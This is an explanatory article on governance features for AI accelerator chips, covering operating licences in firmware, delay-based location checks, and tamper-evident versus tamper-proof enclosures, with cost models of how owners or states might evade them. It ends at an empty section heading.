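# Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware for AI chips: raising the security of governance features in stages

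## Governance features on AI chips and why they need protecting

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) of a grade that only data centres buy, and companies wire them together in very large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer that might use more than 100,000 to train a leading model.

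These chips are easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object in one place, and a handful of companies design and make the most powerful ones. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would probably affect little else.

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, but its officials had no reliable way to tell who held a chip once it had gone abroad, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, 2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors,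 and then shipped them to China.

A governance feature is a function on or beside the accelerator that could help close this gap. It lets someone check where the chip is or what it has done, or it limits what the chip can do.

### From a chip to a data centre

The hardware of NVIDIA, the market leader, shows where such a function could sit. Each board in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems holds two GPUs and a central processor (CPU) that feeds them data. Each tray holds two of these boards, along with power delivery, liquid cooling and networking. A rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, plus trays of switches that let all the GPUs operate as a single machine. NVIDIA sells eight racks, with 576 GPUs, as a SuperPOD, and customers can combine SuperPODs into sites with tens of thousands of GPUs.

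A governance feature could be placed in the GPU itself, in a separate security chip on the board, or in the networking equipment. A protective barrier could go around one chip, a tray or a whole rack. Any barrier must let out a great deal of heat and allow for repairs. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must swap units periodically, and NVIDIA has designed the Vera Rubin tray to be assembled in about five minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for the previous generation. Easy servicing means that people will routinely open these machines for innocent reasons.

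Attackers can also exploit the joints between components. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI work. These reports show that altering GPU hardware in bulk is already a business, although the workshops were not attacking a governance feature.

### The security functions already on the chip

Governance features would build on functions that many chips have today. The lowest-level of these is firmware, the code that runs a device's own components, such as the fan on a graphics card. Firmware sits beneath the operating system, so whoever controls it has a lot of influence over what the chip permits and reports.

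Manufacturers therefore sign their firmware digitally. The maker uses a secret private key to produce a signature for one exact file, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature matches the file. If someone alters a single character of a signed phone update, the check fails and the phone rejects the update.

Secure boot applies this check each time a device starts. It is why an iPhone loads only an operating system that Apple has approved. GPUs have it too. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023; updated by NVIDIA in August 2025) explains that both GPU generations run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

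Each check in the start-up sequence relies on the one before it, so the first check must rely on something the device trusts without verification, called the hardware root of trust. In NVIDIA's GPUs, this is a function built into the silicon that verifies a key fused onto the chip. Software cannot rewrite a fused key the way it can overwrite a file.

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off region of a processor, meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. A hospital could use one to analyse patient records on a rented server without showing them to the cloud company. NVIDIA's version joins the GPU to a protected virtual machine on the CPU and encrypts the traffic between the two. The Vera Rubin platform extends this protection to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

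Remote attestation lets a distant party check a device's condition. The device holds its own private key and has shared the matching public key in advance. It takes measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded, signs them and sends them to a verifier, who checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. Google does something similar to confirm that the chips in its data centres remain uncompromised, according to Aarne, Fist and Withers in *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024).

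A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. If a chip's owner could copy the key out of it, they could sign any statement, and the verifier would see nothing wrong.

### Verification and enforcement

Governance features use the information they gather for either verification or enforcement. Verification gives another party trustworthy evidence of what a chip did or where it is, and leaves any response to people. Enforcement makes the chip unable to do what the rules forbid.

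A workload report is a form of verification. Meters on the chip count some measure of activity, such as clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the totals. A regulator could use such reports to check compliance with a rule like the one in US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked), which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how devices could pass signed "receipts" to one another along with their results. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, the receipts would add up to X + Y + Z, and the final report could reveal only that the total was below the legal limit. An owner could also use receipts to account for the full capacity of a data centre and prove that none of it went into a forbidden training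 run.

The performance counters on current GPUs are not reliable meters. Users can reset them, and NVIDIA switches them off in its full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is running. A trustworthy meter would have to keep counting where the owner cannot alter it, without revealing the customer's workload.

A location check is also verification, and the idea behind it is simple physics. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal outruns light, so for a round trip of *t* seconds the chip can be no further away than

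*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip inside a circle of 1,500 kilometres. (Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which brings the realistic figure nearer 1,000.) Several servers together can narrow the area. An owner who slows the reply down only widens the circle, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip it cannot place outside a restricted country. Speeding the reply up is more of a worry. Regulators who want finer estimates have to assume typical internet delays, and a private line faster than the ordinary internet would make the chip look closer than it is. And a copied key defeats the scheme altogether, since a second device in a permitted country could then answer in the first one's name.

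Location verification is the closest to use of the features described here. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and will offer it first on Blackwell chips. Customers install the software themselves, so it can help an honest operator keep an inventory, but a smuggler can leave it off.

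An operating licence is enforcement. It is a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops or slows down, and it has nothing to do with the export licence that a government grants to a seller. Some designs limit the licence by date and others by an amount of computation, which a meter counts down. Intel already sells something similar under the name Intel On Demand, where customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they own. For AI accelerators, O'Gara and colleagues set out a design with three checks:

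- The chip stores the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so the owner cannot forge a licence.
- Each licence names one device, so the owner cannot share it among many.
- Each licence carries a number higher than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice.

Petrie and colleagues consider expiring licences the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. They explain in a footnote that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a "stop" command from the issuer. A licence's expiry takes effect without any message reaching the chip.

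Verification and enforcement can work together, for instance if the issuer renews a licence only for chips that pass a location check. Enforcement prevents violations outright, while verification needs someone willing and able to punish them. But enforcement is somewhat harder to build, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, and it gives whoever sets the rules considerable power that is easy to use. The later CNAS paper suggests that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several parties, including both governments and companies.

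### When the owner is the attacker

All of these features depend on a few keys, counters and checks that the chip's owner must not be able to copy, reset or bypass. Designers of chip security have mostly worked to protect users' secrets from other people, but with governance features, O'Gara and colleagues write, "the users themselves could be attackers".

Confidential computing, the commercial use of trusted execution environments, comes closest to the problem because it already treats the company that runs the server as a possible snoop. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the threats that NVIDIA's design addresses include software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as a device fitted between chip and board to record the traffic. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, since a large provider could lose contracts and its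 reputation if it took a customer's GPU apart.

A buyer who wants to escape a governance feature, by contrast, owns the chip and may keep it in a building that no outsider enters. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years, which gives the buyer plenty of time to study it. A wealthy buyer can also afford to ruin some chips while learning how to defeat the rest. Electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion-beam machines that can alter those circuits after manufacture are both falling in price. Chipmakers cannot easily keep such methods to themselves, because the industry needs them to find faults in its own products.

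Some mass-market products already restrict what their owners can do. The iPhone blocks unapproved software, and many multiplayer games check a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples are weaker evidence that such restrictions can hold against a government or a large company, which could gain a serious economic or military advantage by removing them from thousands of accelerators, far more than a player gains by cheating in a game. Both CNAS papers concluded that commercial versions of these functions generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

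### The proposed sequence of stages

Aarne, Fist and Withers thought governance could begin before chips were able to withstand such an attacker. Their January 2024 CNAS report proposed introducing protection in stages, each useful in its own right.

In the short term, manufacturers would send exported chips firmware updates that install an early version of the operating licence and tie it to the terms of the chip's export licence. The report presented this as an extra precaution for chips that would be exported anyway to places with a high risk of smuggling.

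The next step would make devices tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent trace. According to the report, this could be enough wherever inspectors can visit the hardware from time to time. Later generations of chips would add stronger protection, moving towards full "tamper-proofing", the report's term for security strong enough to reduce the need for physical inspections.

The end goal is a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. Compulsory updates would let the manufacturer repair a flaw even if the chip's owner would rather keep it. The authors judged that current AI chips had some of the necessary parts and that physical security would be the main technical challenge. They estimated that leading firms would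 need 18 months to four years of work.

Alongside the engineering, governments would need a way to track who owns each chip and, at some stages, to carry out inspections. The US Department of Commerce would grant export licences according to a chip's security features, so that better-protected chips could go to riskier countries. A government programme would pay outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, perhaps starting with a public prize for finding flaws in chips already on sale.

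The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design that belongs at the last stage. Petrie and colleagues describe it as two components added to an AI chip, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is an auxiliary chip that monitors all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip, and can sign reports about them or enforce a set of rules. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around both chips. If it detects an intrusion, it erases the secrets stored on them, including the key used to sign the reports, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers want the enclosure to resist tampering even by states, though they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

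## Tamper-evident and tamper-proof: the terms and the attackers they answer

CNAS proposed a sequence in which tamper-evident chips come before tamper-proof ones. The two work quite differently. A tamper-evident chip is useful only if someone inspects it, whereas tamper-proofing is meant to make inspection largely unnecessary.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *tampering* as any intentional, unauthorised act that modifies a system, its behaviour or its data. When a chip's owner modifies it, the act is unauthorised only because it breaks the rules attached to the chip.

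### One box, four kinds of protection

An example is a metal box, the size of a server tray, that contains an accelerator and a small security chip. The security chip holds the key for signing reports and can stop the accelerator if its licence runs out. The owner wants to copy the key or cut the connection between the two chips.

A tamper-evident box has something like a seal across its lid. The owner can break the seal, open the box with ordinary tools and change anything inside, but they cannot restore the seal, so the next inspector will see the damage. The seal does not slow the owner down, so it is useful only if someone later inspects the box.

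A tamper-resistant box is hard to open. It might have thick walls and chips set in hard resin, so that getting in takes skill, equipment and time. This protection works without inspectors, but on its own it leaves no record of a break-in, so an owner who gets in can go on signing reports as if nothing had happened.

A tamper-responsive box has sensors in its walls and usually a battery to power them. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the box erases the key, and some designs also permanently disable the accelerator. The box responds without human help, but only to the kinds of intrusion its sensors can detect.

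Calling a box tamper-proof means judging that it resists and responds to tampering well enough for outsiders to trust it without inspecting it. The term does not refer to a technique separate from resistance and response.

Tamper evidence and tamper resistance can serve the same purpose. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020), describes how engineers rethought the transport of secret keys after the Walker family had sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years. The engineers wanted to make stolen keys worthless, either by carrying keys in devices from which they were hard to extract or by using devices that made any theft obvious, since a navy that knows a key has leaked can stop using it.

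Real products combine these approaches. *Physical Security*, part of an Entrust manual, describes a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys. The HSM is a card with a layer of epoxy that both resists tampering and shows signs of it. If the card detects an abnormal temperature or voltage, a low battery or a failed sensor, it erases its unprotected secrets and enters an error state. Entrust still tells customers how to inspect the card.

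Official standards stack the grades on top of one another. NIST's *FIPS 140-3* (2009), a draft of the US standard for cryptographic devices, set out four levels:

- Level 1 required no physical protection beyond ordinary production-grade parts.
- Level 2 added tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that an attacker must break to reach the secrets.
- Level 3 added a response, for instance circuits that erase the secrets when someone opens a cover.
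- Level 4 extended this protection all the way round the device, so that it could operate in places with no physical security of their own.

The current international standard, from ISO/IEC (2025), also has four levels. Even for Level 4, the highest, the American draft described only "a high probability" that the device would detect an intrusion.

These protections all address attackers who physically break into the device. An attacker who finds a firmware flaw may be able to exploit it over a network without breaking the seal or triggering the sensors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part series on flexHEGs, list protection against non-invasive attacks as a separate requirement because an attacker can repeat such attacks on many devices.

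### Tamper-proof against whom?

NIST's *anti-tamper* entry, written for US defence systems, includes measures that "delay exploitation" of sensitive technology. For AI chips, a long enough delay could be as good as prevention. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one comes out. A chip bought just before its successor's launch would need protection for about that long.

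How long a protection lasts depends on who is attacking it. When IBM launched a security module called the 4753, it sorted attackers into three classes, which were clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. According to Anderson, an ordinary microcontroller is designed to stop clever outsiders, the early 4753 was designed to stop insiders, and its successor, the 4758, was designed to stop funded organisations. A device could therefore work as designed and still fall to an attacker from the next class up.

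The capabilities of each attacker class also change over time. Anderson notes that clever outsiders now rent equipment that once belonged to funded organisations, such as ion-beam machines at about a hundred dollars an hour.

An attacker's motive matters as much as their equipment. In 1986, when Anderson was working as a banker, a smartcard vendor assured him that the cards had to be secure because the machinery for making them cost $20 million. For several years hardly anyone had a reason to test this claim. Phone companies used the cards as SIMs, and a customer who cracked one could only charge calls to their own account. Then satellite broadcasters adopted smartcards, and in 1993 they encrypted *Star Trek*, which people across Europe had been watching on British channels. Viewers in Germany had no legal way to buy access. Engineering students went looking for vulnerabilities, and a black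 market in forged cards soon developed. A governance feature could similarly give an AI chip's owner a reason to attack it, by putting a security function between the owner and something very valuable.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. Security against governments would be the hardest to achieve. O'Gara and colleagues think governance features may need it, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems. Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to get past, but they add that states can probably do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A product that met the top grade of a commercial standard might therefore be tamper-proof enough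 for a regulator dealing with companies but not for a treaty between great powers.

### Who the attackers are

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a governance feature, including a company that only wants to evade a regulation. Its report considers three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial.

A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea from Aumann and Lindell's work in cryptography and explains that cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. An overt adversary does not mind being seen breaking the rules, so it can attack as often as it likes, by any means it has.

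Petrie and Aarne apply this distinction to four uses of a flexHEG. In one, domestic oversight, a government checks the AI developers under its own laws, and these developers are treated as covert adversaries. A company that tampered with its chips would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. If inspections were random, it could alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one of the larger known deceptions of this type. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because dozens of employees were involved and the cars still passed their tests.

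When the flexHEG verifies compliance with a treaty, the potential attacker is a state. The state still has to hide its tampering, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and it may have had a chance to plant weaknesses by helping to design or manufacture the hardware. When the flexHEG enforces a treaty, the state may also decide to break its commitments openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts then searching for flaws.

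In the last, defensive use, an AI developer might want the same hardware to stop outsiders or rogue employees from stealing its models. The hardware's owner then wants the protection to work, and the attacker may need to break only one device, because a single accelerator can give access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

Ansari sorts attackers by ability instead. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or licence checks, or disguise their workloads. Ansari thinks that current techniques, properly applied, can deal with this. Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive countries can also attack the hardware physically, but only selectively. For example, they might measure a chip's power use to infer a key, or disturb its voltage at a critical moment. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible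 that even states would do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor planted during design or manufacture.

These schemes only partly overlap, because CNAS's settings concern whether the attacker hides and Ansari's tiers concern what the attacker can do. The table shows roughly how they correspond.

| Use of the flexHEG | CNAS setting | Ansari's tier | Devices the attacker needs |
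|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Commercial actors | Enough to be useful, few enough to explain away |
| Treaty verification | Covertly adversarial | States | Many, without anyone noticing |
| Treaty enforcement | Covertly, then perhaps openly adversarial | States | Thousands or more |
| Defence of the owner's models | No close match, as the owner is the defender | Any | Possibly one |

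Smuggling, the problem CNAS wanted to tackle first, has no row of its own. A company that buys smuggled chips may have only a commercial actor's skills, or it may belong in Ansari's middle tier. The company has to be covert while the chips are in transit. Once they are in a building that no foreign inspector can enter, it faces no penalty for a broken seal and can behave like an overt adversary without being a state. Whether an attacker is covert therefore depends partly on whether anyone can punish it.

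### Evidence for verification, response for enforcement

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, and that guarantees about future use also need a tamper response. Their case for the first claim can be set out in four steps:

1. The owner of the chips wants others to believe its reports about past work. If it stopped caring and broke the rules openly, there would be nothing left to verify.
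2. To gain much by cheating, it would have to tamper with a large number of devices.
3. Tampering leaves traces, and on a large number of devices inspectors would find some of them.
4. The other parties would then stop trusting the owner's reports, and the owner would face whatever penalty they had agreed on.

If all four hold, the enclosure does not have to keep anyone out. The case for needing a response starts from a different kind of promise:

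1. A guarantee about future use means that the chip will be unable to do something later, even if its owner changes its mind.
2. An owner that has changed its mind openly does not care about leaving traces.
3. Traces do not stop a chip from working. They only give other people a reason to act, and those people may by then have no access to the chip.
4. So the enclosure itself has to disable the accelerator, before the attacker can remove the rule or extract the key.

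The argument for verification seems sound, but it depends heavily on timing. Petrie and Aarne recommend tamper-evident enclosures for cases where misuse does not need to be prevented immediately. They mention elsewhere that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in 56 days. A forbidden run of that length could start and finish between two quarterly inspections. The inspectors would still find the broken seals, but the model would already exist and its owner could have copied it anywhere. Tamper evidence may therefore come too late to enforce a rule against building a dangerous model at all.

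Erasing a key in response to tampering does not stop a chip from computing. An HSM exists to protect its keys, so a thief gets nothing once they are erased. An accelerator's owner, however, mainly wants its computing power. Losing the signing key would make the chip's reports worthless, which is enough for verification, but an owner who has given up on reporting no longer needs that key.

One possible fix is to encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware, and derive the decryption key from the enclosure, so that breaking in destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne doubt this would stop a sophisticated attacker. Such an attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. They also discuss more drastic options, such as a burst of excess voltage that ruins critical parts of the chip.

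A middle option is to make licence renewal depend on verified past use, which Petrie and Aarne suggest would allow some guarantees about the future without any change to the hardware. This would work on an owner who wants the next licence, but its effect on an owner who plans to do without licences depends on how hard the licence check is to remove.

### When a state leaves the treaty openly

Suppose a treaty limits what each member may do with its AI chips, and one member announces that it is leaving and sends the inspectors home.

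If a state's enclosures are only tamper-evident, its technicians can open them and disconnect the security chips. The broken seals show only what the government has already announced. The state keeps all its computing power, and the other members can respond only with the tools they would have had anyway, such as sanctions.

If the chips need licences and their enclosures respond to tampering, the other members can stop issuing licences, and the chips will stop working when their current licences expire. Opening an enclosure by ordinary means destroys the chip inside, so the departing state has to find a way past the sensors and will probably lose some chips while learning. If it finds a reliable method, it can use it on the rest. The tamper response still gives the other members time and makes leaving more expensive.

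A careful government would try to develop the method before announcing anything. Until it announces, it is still a covert adversary, and tamper evidence is useful because the government must hide every enclosure it opens for practice from inspectors or explain it away. An enclosure meant for enforcement should therefore leave traces of tampering as well as respond to it.

Ansari argues instead that the right standard for states is the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of cheating but do not try to make it impossible. That standard is suited to catching a state that wants to cheat while staying in the treaty, but it offers little against one that withdraws, and on that case Petrie and Aarne have the better argument.

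The two papers also differ on how far physical attacks can scale. Petrie and Aarne think a state could systematically disable the protection on many accelerators, depending on how often the modification succeeds, what equipment it needs, and how long it takes. Ansari doubts that attacks can scale when they involve editing or probing the circuits of individual chips, which is slow laboratory work. Getting through the enclosure and cutting a connection might be much quicker, and more like the bulk rebuilding of consumer graphics cards. But nobody has published a cost per device for defeating a good enclosure around an AI accelerator.

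Governments may have their own reasons to prefer seals. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor in a flexHEG and use it to sabotage another country's accelerators, on a signal or at a set time. A tamper response that disables the chip already provides most of the mechanism for such an attack. A government that would accept inspections might well refuse to install hardware that can destroy itself in its data centres.

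### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to be more expensive than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances, but they do not ask for perfect security. A simple calculation illustrates this, using hypothetical figures rather than estimates for a real chip.

Let *n* be the number of devices that an attacker frees from a rule, *v* the value of freeing each one, *c* the cost of doing so per device, and *F* the fixed cost of developing the attack. The attack pays when

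*n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*.

Suppose an attack has a fixed cost of $5 million and each compromised device is worth $20,000 to the attacker. If the attacker finds a software flaw that costs $50 per device to exploit, each device nets $19,950, and the attack becomes profitable at 251 devices. If the attack instead requires physical work costing $25,000 per device, the attacker loses $5,000 on each one, so attacking more devices only increases the loss.

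| Illustrative case | *F* | *v* | *c* | Pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | $5 million | $20,000 | $50 | 251 devices |
| Software flaw, bought from someone else | $100,000 | $20,000 | $50 | 6 devices |
| Physical work | $5 million | $20,000 | $25,000 | Never |
| Physical work by a state that values each chip more highly | $5 million | $100,000 | $25,000 | 67 devices |

Raising the fixed cost does not help much against a large owner. Even if the software flaw cost $50 million to find, the attack would be profitable at 2,507 devices or more, a small fraction of a 100,000-device cluster. The fixed cost also may not stay high, since whoever finds a flaw can sell it. Petrie and Aarne expect that companies might buy information about such flaws.

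If an attack costs more per device than the device is worth to the attacker, it isn't worthwhile at any scale, but a device's value depends on who is attacking. With the same enclosure, a physical attack that is never worthwhile for a company becomes worthwhile for a state at 67 devices or more. To a thief who wants the model stored on the chip, one device could be worth many millions.

A tamper response raises the cost per device by making failure expensive. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and half succeed. If a failed attempt does no damage, the attacker can try again, and each success costs $10,000 on average. If every failure destroys an accelerator worth $30,000, each success costs $40,000 on average. If each success is worth $20,000 to the attacker, the attack becomes profitable at 501 devices without the tamper response and is never profitable with it.

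Tamper evidence works on another part of the sum, the expected penalty. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught and *P* the cost to the attacker if that happens. A covert adversary goes ahead only when

*n*(*v* − *c*) > *F* + *pP*.

With a 10% chance of a $500 million penalty, the expected penalty is $50 million, and the software attack becomes profitable at 2,757 devices instead of 251. That would still not deter an owner with 100,000 devices, who stands to gain almost $2 billion. Deterring that owner would take a penalty of about $20 billion at a 10% chance of detection, or $2.2 billion at 90%. Random inspections help because an inspector is more likely to find an opened device if the owner has opened many. They would help less against a software attack, which breaks no seals, so detection would have to depend on other sources, such as whistleblowers.

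A state that has announced its departure from a treaty has already accepted the penalty for leaving, whether or not it tampers with its chips. The term *pP* therefore drops out of its calculation, and the software attack is again worthwhile at 251 devices or more.

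## Restrictions in firmware

The first stage of the CNAS sequence, a firmware update that installs an operating licence, needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, designed a deliberately minimal version. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, so existing chips could have it within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. The firmware and hardware versions would use the same licence format, so a regulator could set up its approval process early and keep it when better-protected chips arrived.

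### From start-up to shutdown

A chip running Petrie's firmware goes through these steps:

1. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. An owner who rewrites the firmware to skip the licence check cannot sign the result, so the chip will not start with it.
2. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a minimum value, held in memory that can only count upwards. This is called rollback protection. Without it, the owner could go back to a genuine, signed release from before licences existed.
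3. The firmware looks for a licence, which is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip, a serial number and the regulator's signature. It rejects a licence that is forged, made out to another chip or already used.
4. If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records its serial number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance. The chip then works normally.
5. The allowance counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computation.

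A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose this measure because every AI chip can count cycles, and because the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use, which is easy to write a rule about. His example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At two billion cycles per second, a round figure for a modern GPU, the licence would last just under six days.

Petrie built partly on *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues that considered more kinds of meter. As O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, a chip could also measure arithmetic operations, energy use or data transfers. Measuring traffic between GPUs, for instance, would help identify training runs spread over many chips.

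An expired licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it, or restrict one function, such as memory transfers. Slowing does less harm to an honest customer whose renewal is late, but it leaves an owner of many chips with some computing power. If expired chips ran at 1% of normal speed, 100,000 of them could still do as much arithmetic as 1,000 unrestricted chips, about half the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

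### How long a licence should last

A regulator can stop a chip by issuing no more licences and waiting for the current one to expire. Shorter licences let the regulator stop the chip sooner, but the chip's memory may limit how short they can be.

The firmware needs to record used serial numbers somewhere the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie prefers the same kind of one-way fuse memory that stores the minimum firmware version, and he guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each licence uses one bit and the chip has to last three years, each licence must cover about 11 days with 100 spare bits, or 55 days with 20, which is almost the full length of DeepSeek's 56-day training run. In the basic design, switching the chip off also forfeits the rest of the current licence, so ordinary maintenance would use up bits too.

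Petrie's alternative needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number, and the owner sends this request to the regulator to sign. An old reply will not match the new number. The drawback is that every restart depends on a reply from the regulator, whereas a data centre with no outside connection can load stored licences in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that these licences could arrive on physical media.

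An owner who expects approvals to stop can also stockpile licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier licences before they issue more. They would probably have to allow some reserve, because a data centre without one would shut down whenever the licensing system failed. That reserve would also keep the data centre running for a while after a ban.

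### Which chips would get the update

New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and the minimum version raised. Owners of chips already sold have to install the update, and the older firmware keeps working until the minimum version changes. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or make updating a condition of easier export approval for future purchases. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. A signed report from the chip would then confirm the change, although manufacturers might first have to add the minimum version to the report.

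A smuggler who already has the chips has little reason to accept any of these offers, so many chips would remain unrestricted. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. A licence introduced through an update would mostly constrain new exports and owners who want to stay on good terms with the manufacturer or the US government.

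For chips that do depend on licences, CNAS sees renewal as a way to make owners install later security fixes.

### Checking location by signal delay

Location checks are the other governance feature that could be added without new hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a software-only check based on signal delay looked feasible and relatively cheap. It would be much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and identifying a chip's country does not take much precision.

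*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more reserved. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections meet all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fall short on security.

The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. The result depends on the costs and smuggling patterns the team chose to model, but the range of scenarios makes it hard to argue for inspections as the main method. Inspections are still useful for follow-up, because a suspicious delay does not show who moved a chip or where it went. The researchers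 expect location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter.

The timing servers also need protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock them offline or interfere with their clocks, and that an internet provider working with the chip's owner could make the timings easier to fake. They recommend using many well-protected servers and repeating the measurements. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

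Nvidia's optional location software already uses signal delay. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a US bill to require location verification, Nvidia agrees it can implement such checks in software. The dispute is therefore more about whether customers should be able to decline the check, and whether an owner could spoof it, than about whether it can be built.

### What current accelerators have, and what they leave out

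Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public description of the H100, a GPU widely used for AI, that the chip already had the most important features for his design. A security device checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts, enforces rollback protection and can revoke keys. He could not tell how much secure memory was left for recording licences.

Nvidia GPUs also seem to have processors that could run the licensing code. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, used for jobs such as managing the chip. One group has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Because these processors are on the same piece of silicon as the rest of the GPU, their signals would be harder to interfere with than those of a separate security chip. But the design is proprietary, so outside auditors would have trouble confirming that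 the firmware does what Nvidia and the regulator say it does.

Confidential computing has expanded quickly. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked within a single server. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every data connection across a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This includes NVLink, the network that joins the GPUs. An owner who taps one of these connections should see only encrypted data. The encryption would also help protect any usage records that the GPUs pass to one another.

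But the encryption keys are inside the chips. Nvidia's white paper on the two previous generations excluded sophisticated physical attacks on the chips, and encrypting more of the wiring does not address those attacks. Petrie and Aarne note that security researchers also sometimes find ways to break into trusted execution environments without any physical tampering.

Another limit of confidential computing as a governance feature is that it can only verify. It can produce good evidence that a developer ran a particular program, but the developer can switch to a different program that produces no evidence. Preventing this requires something like a licence that the chip checks regardless of what software the owner runs.

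### One flaw can open every chip

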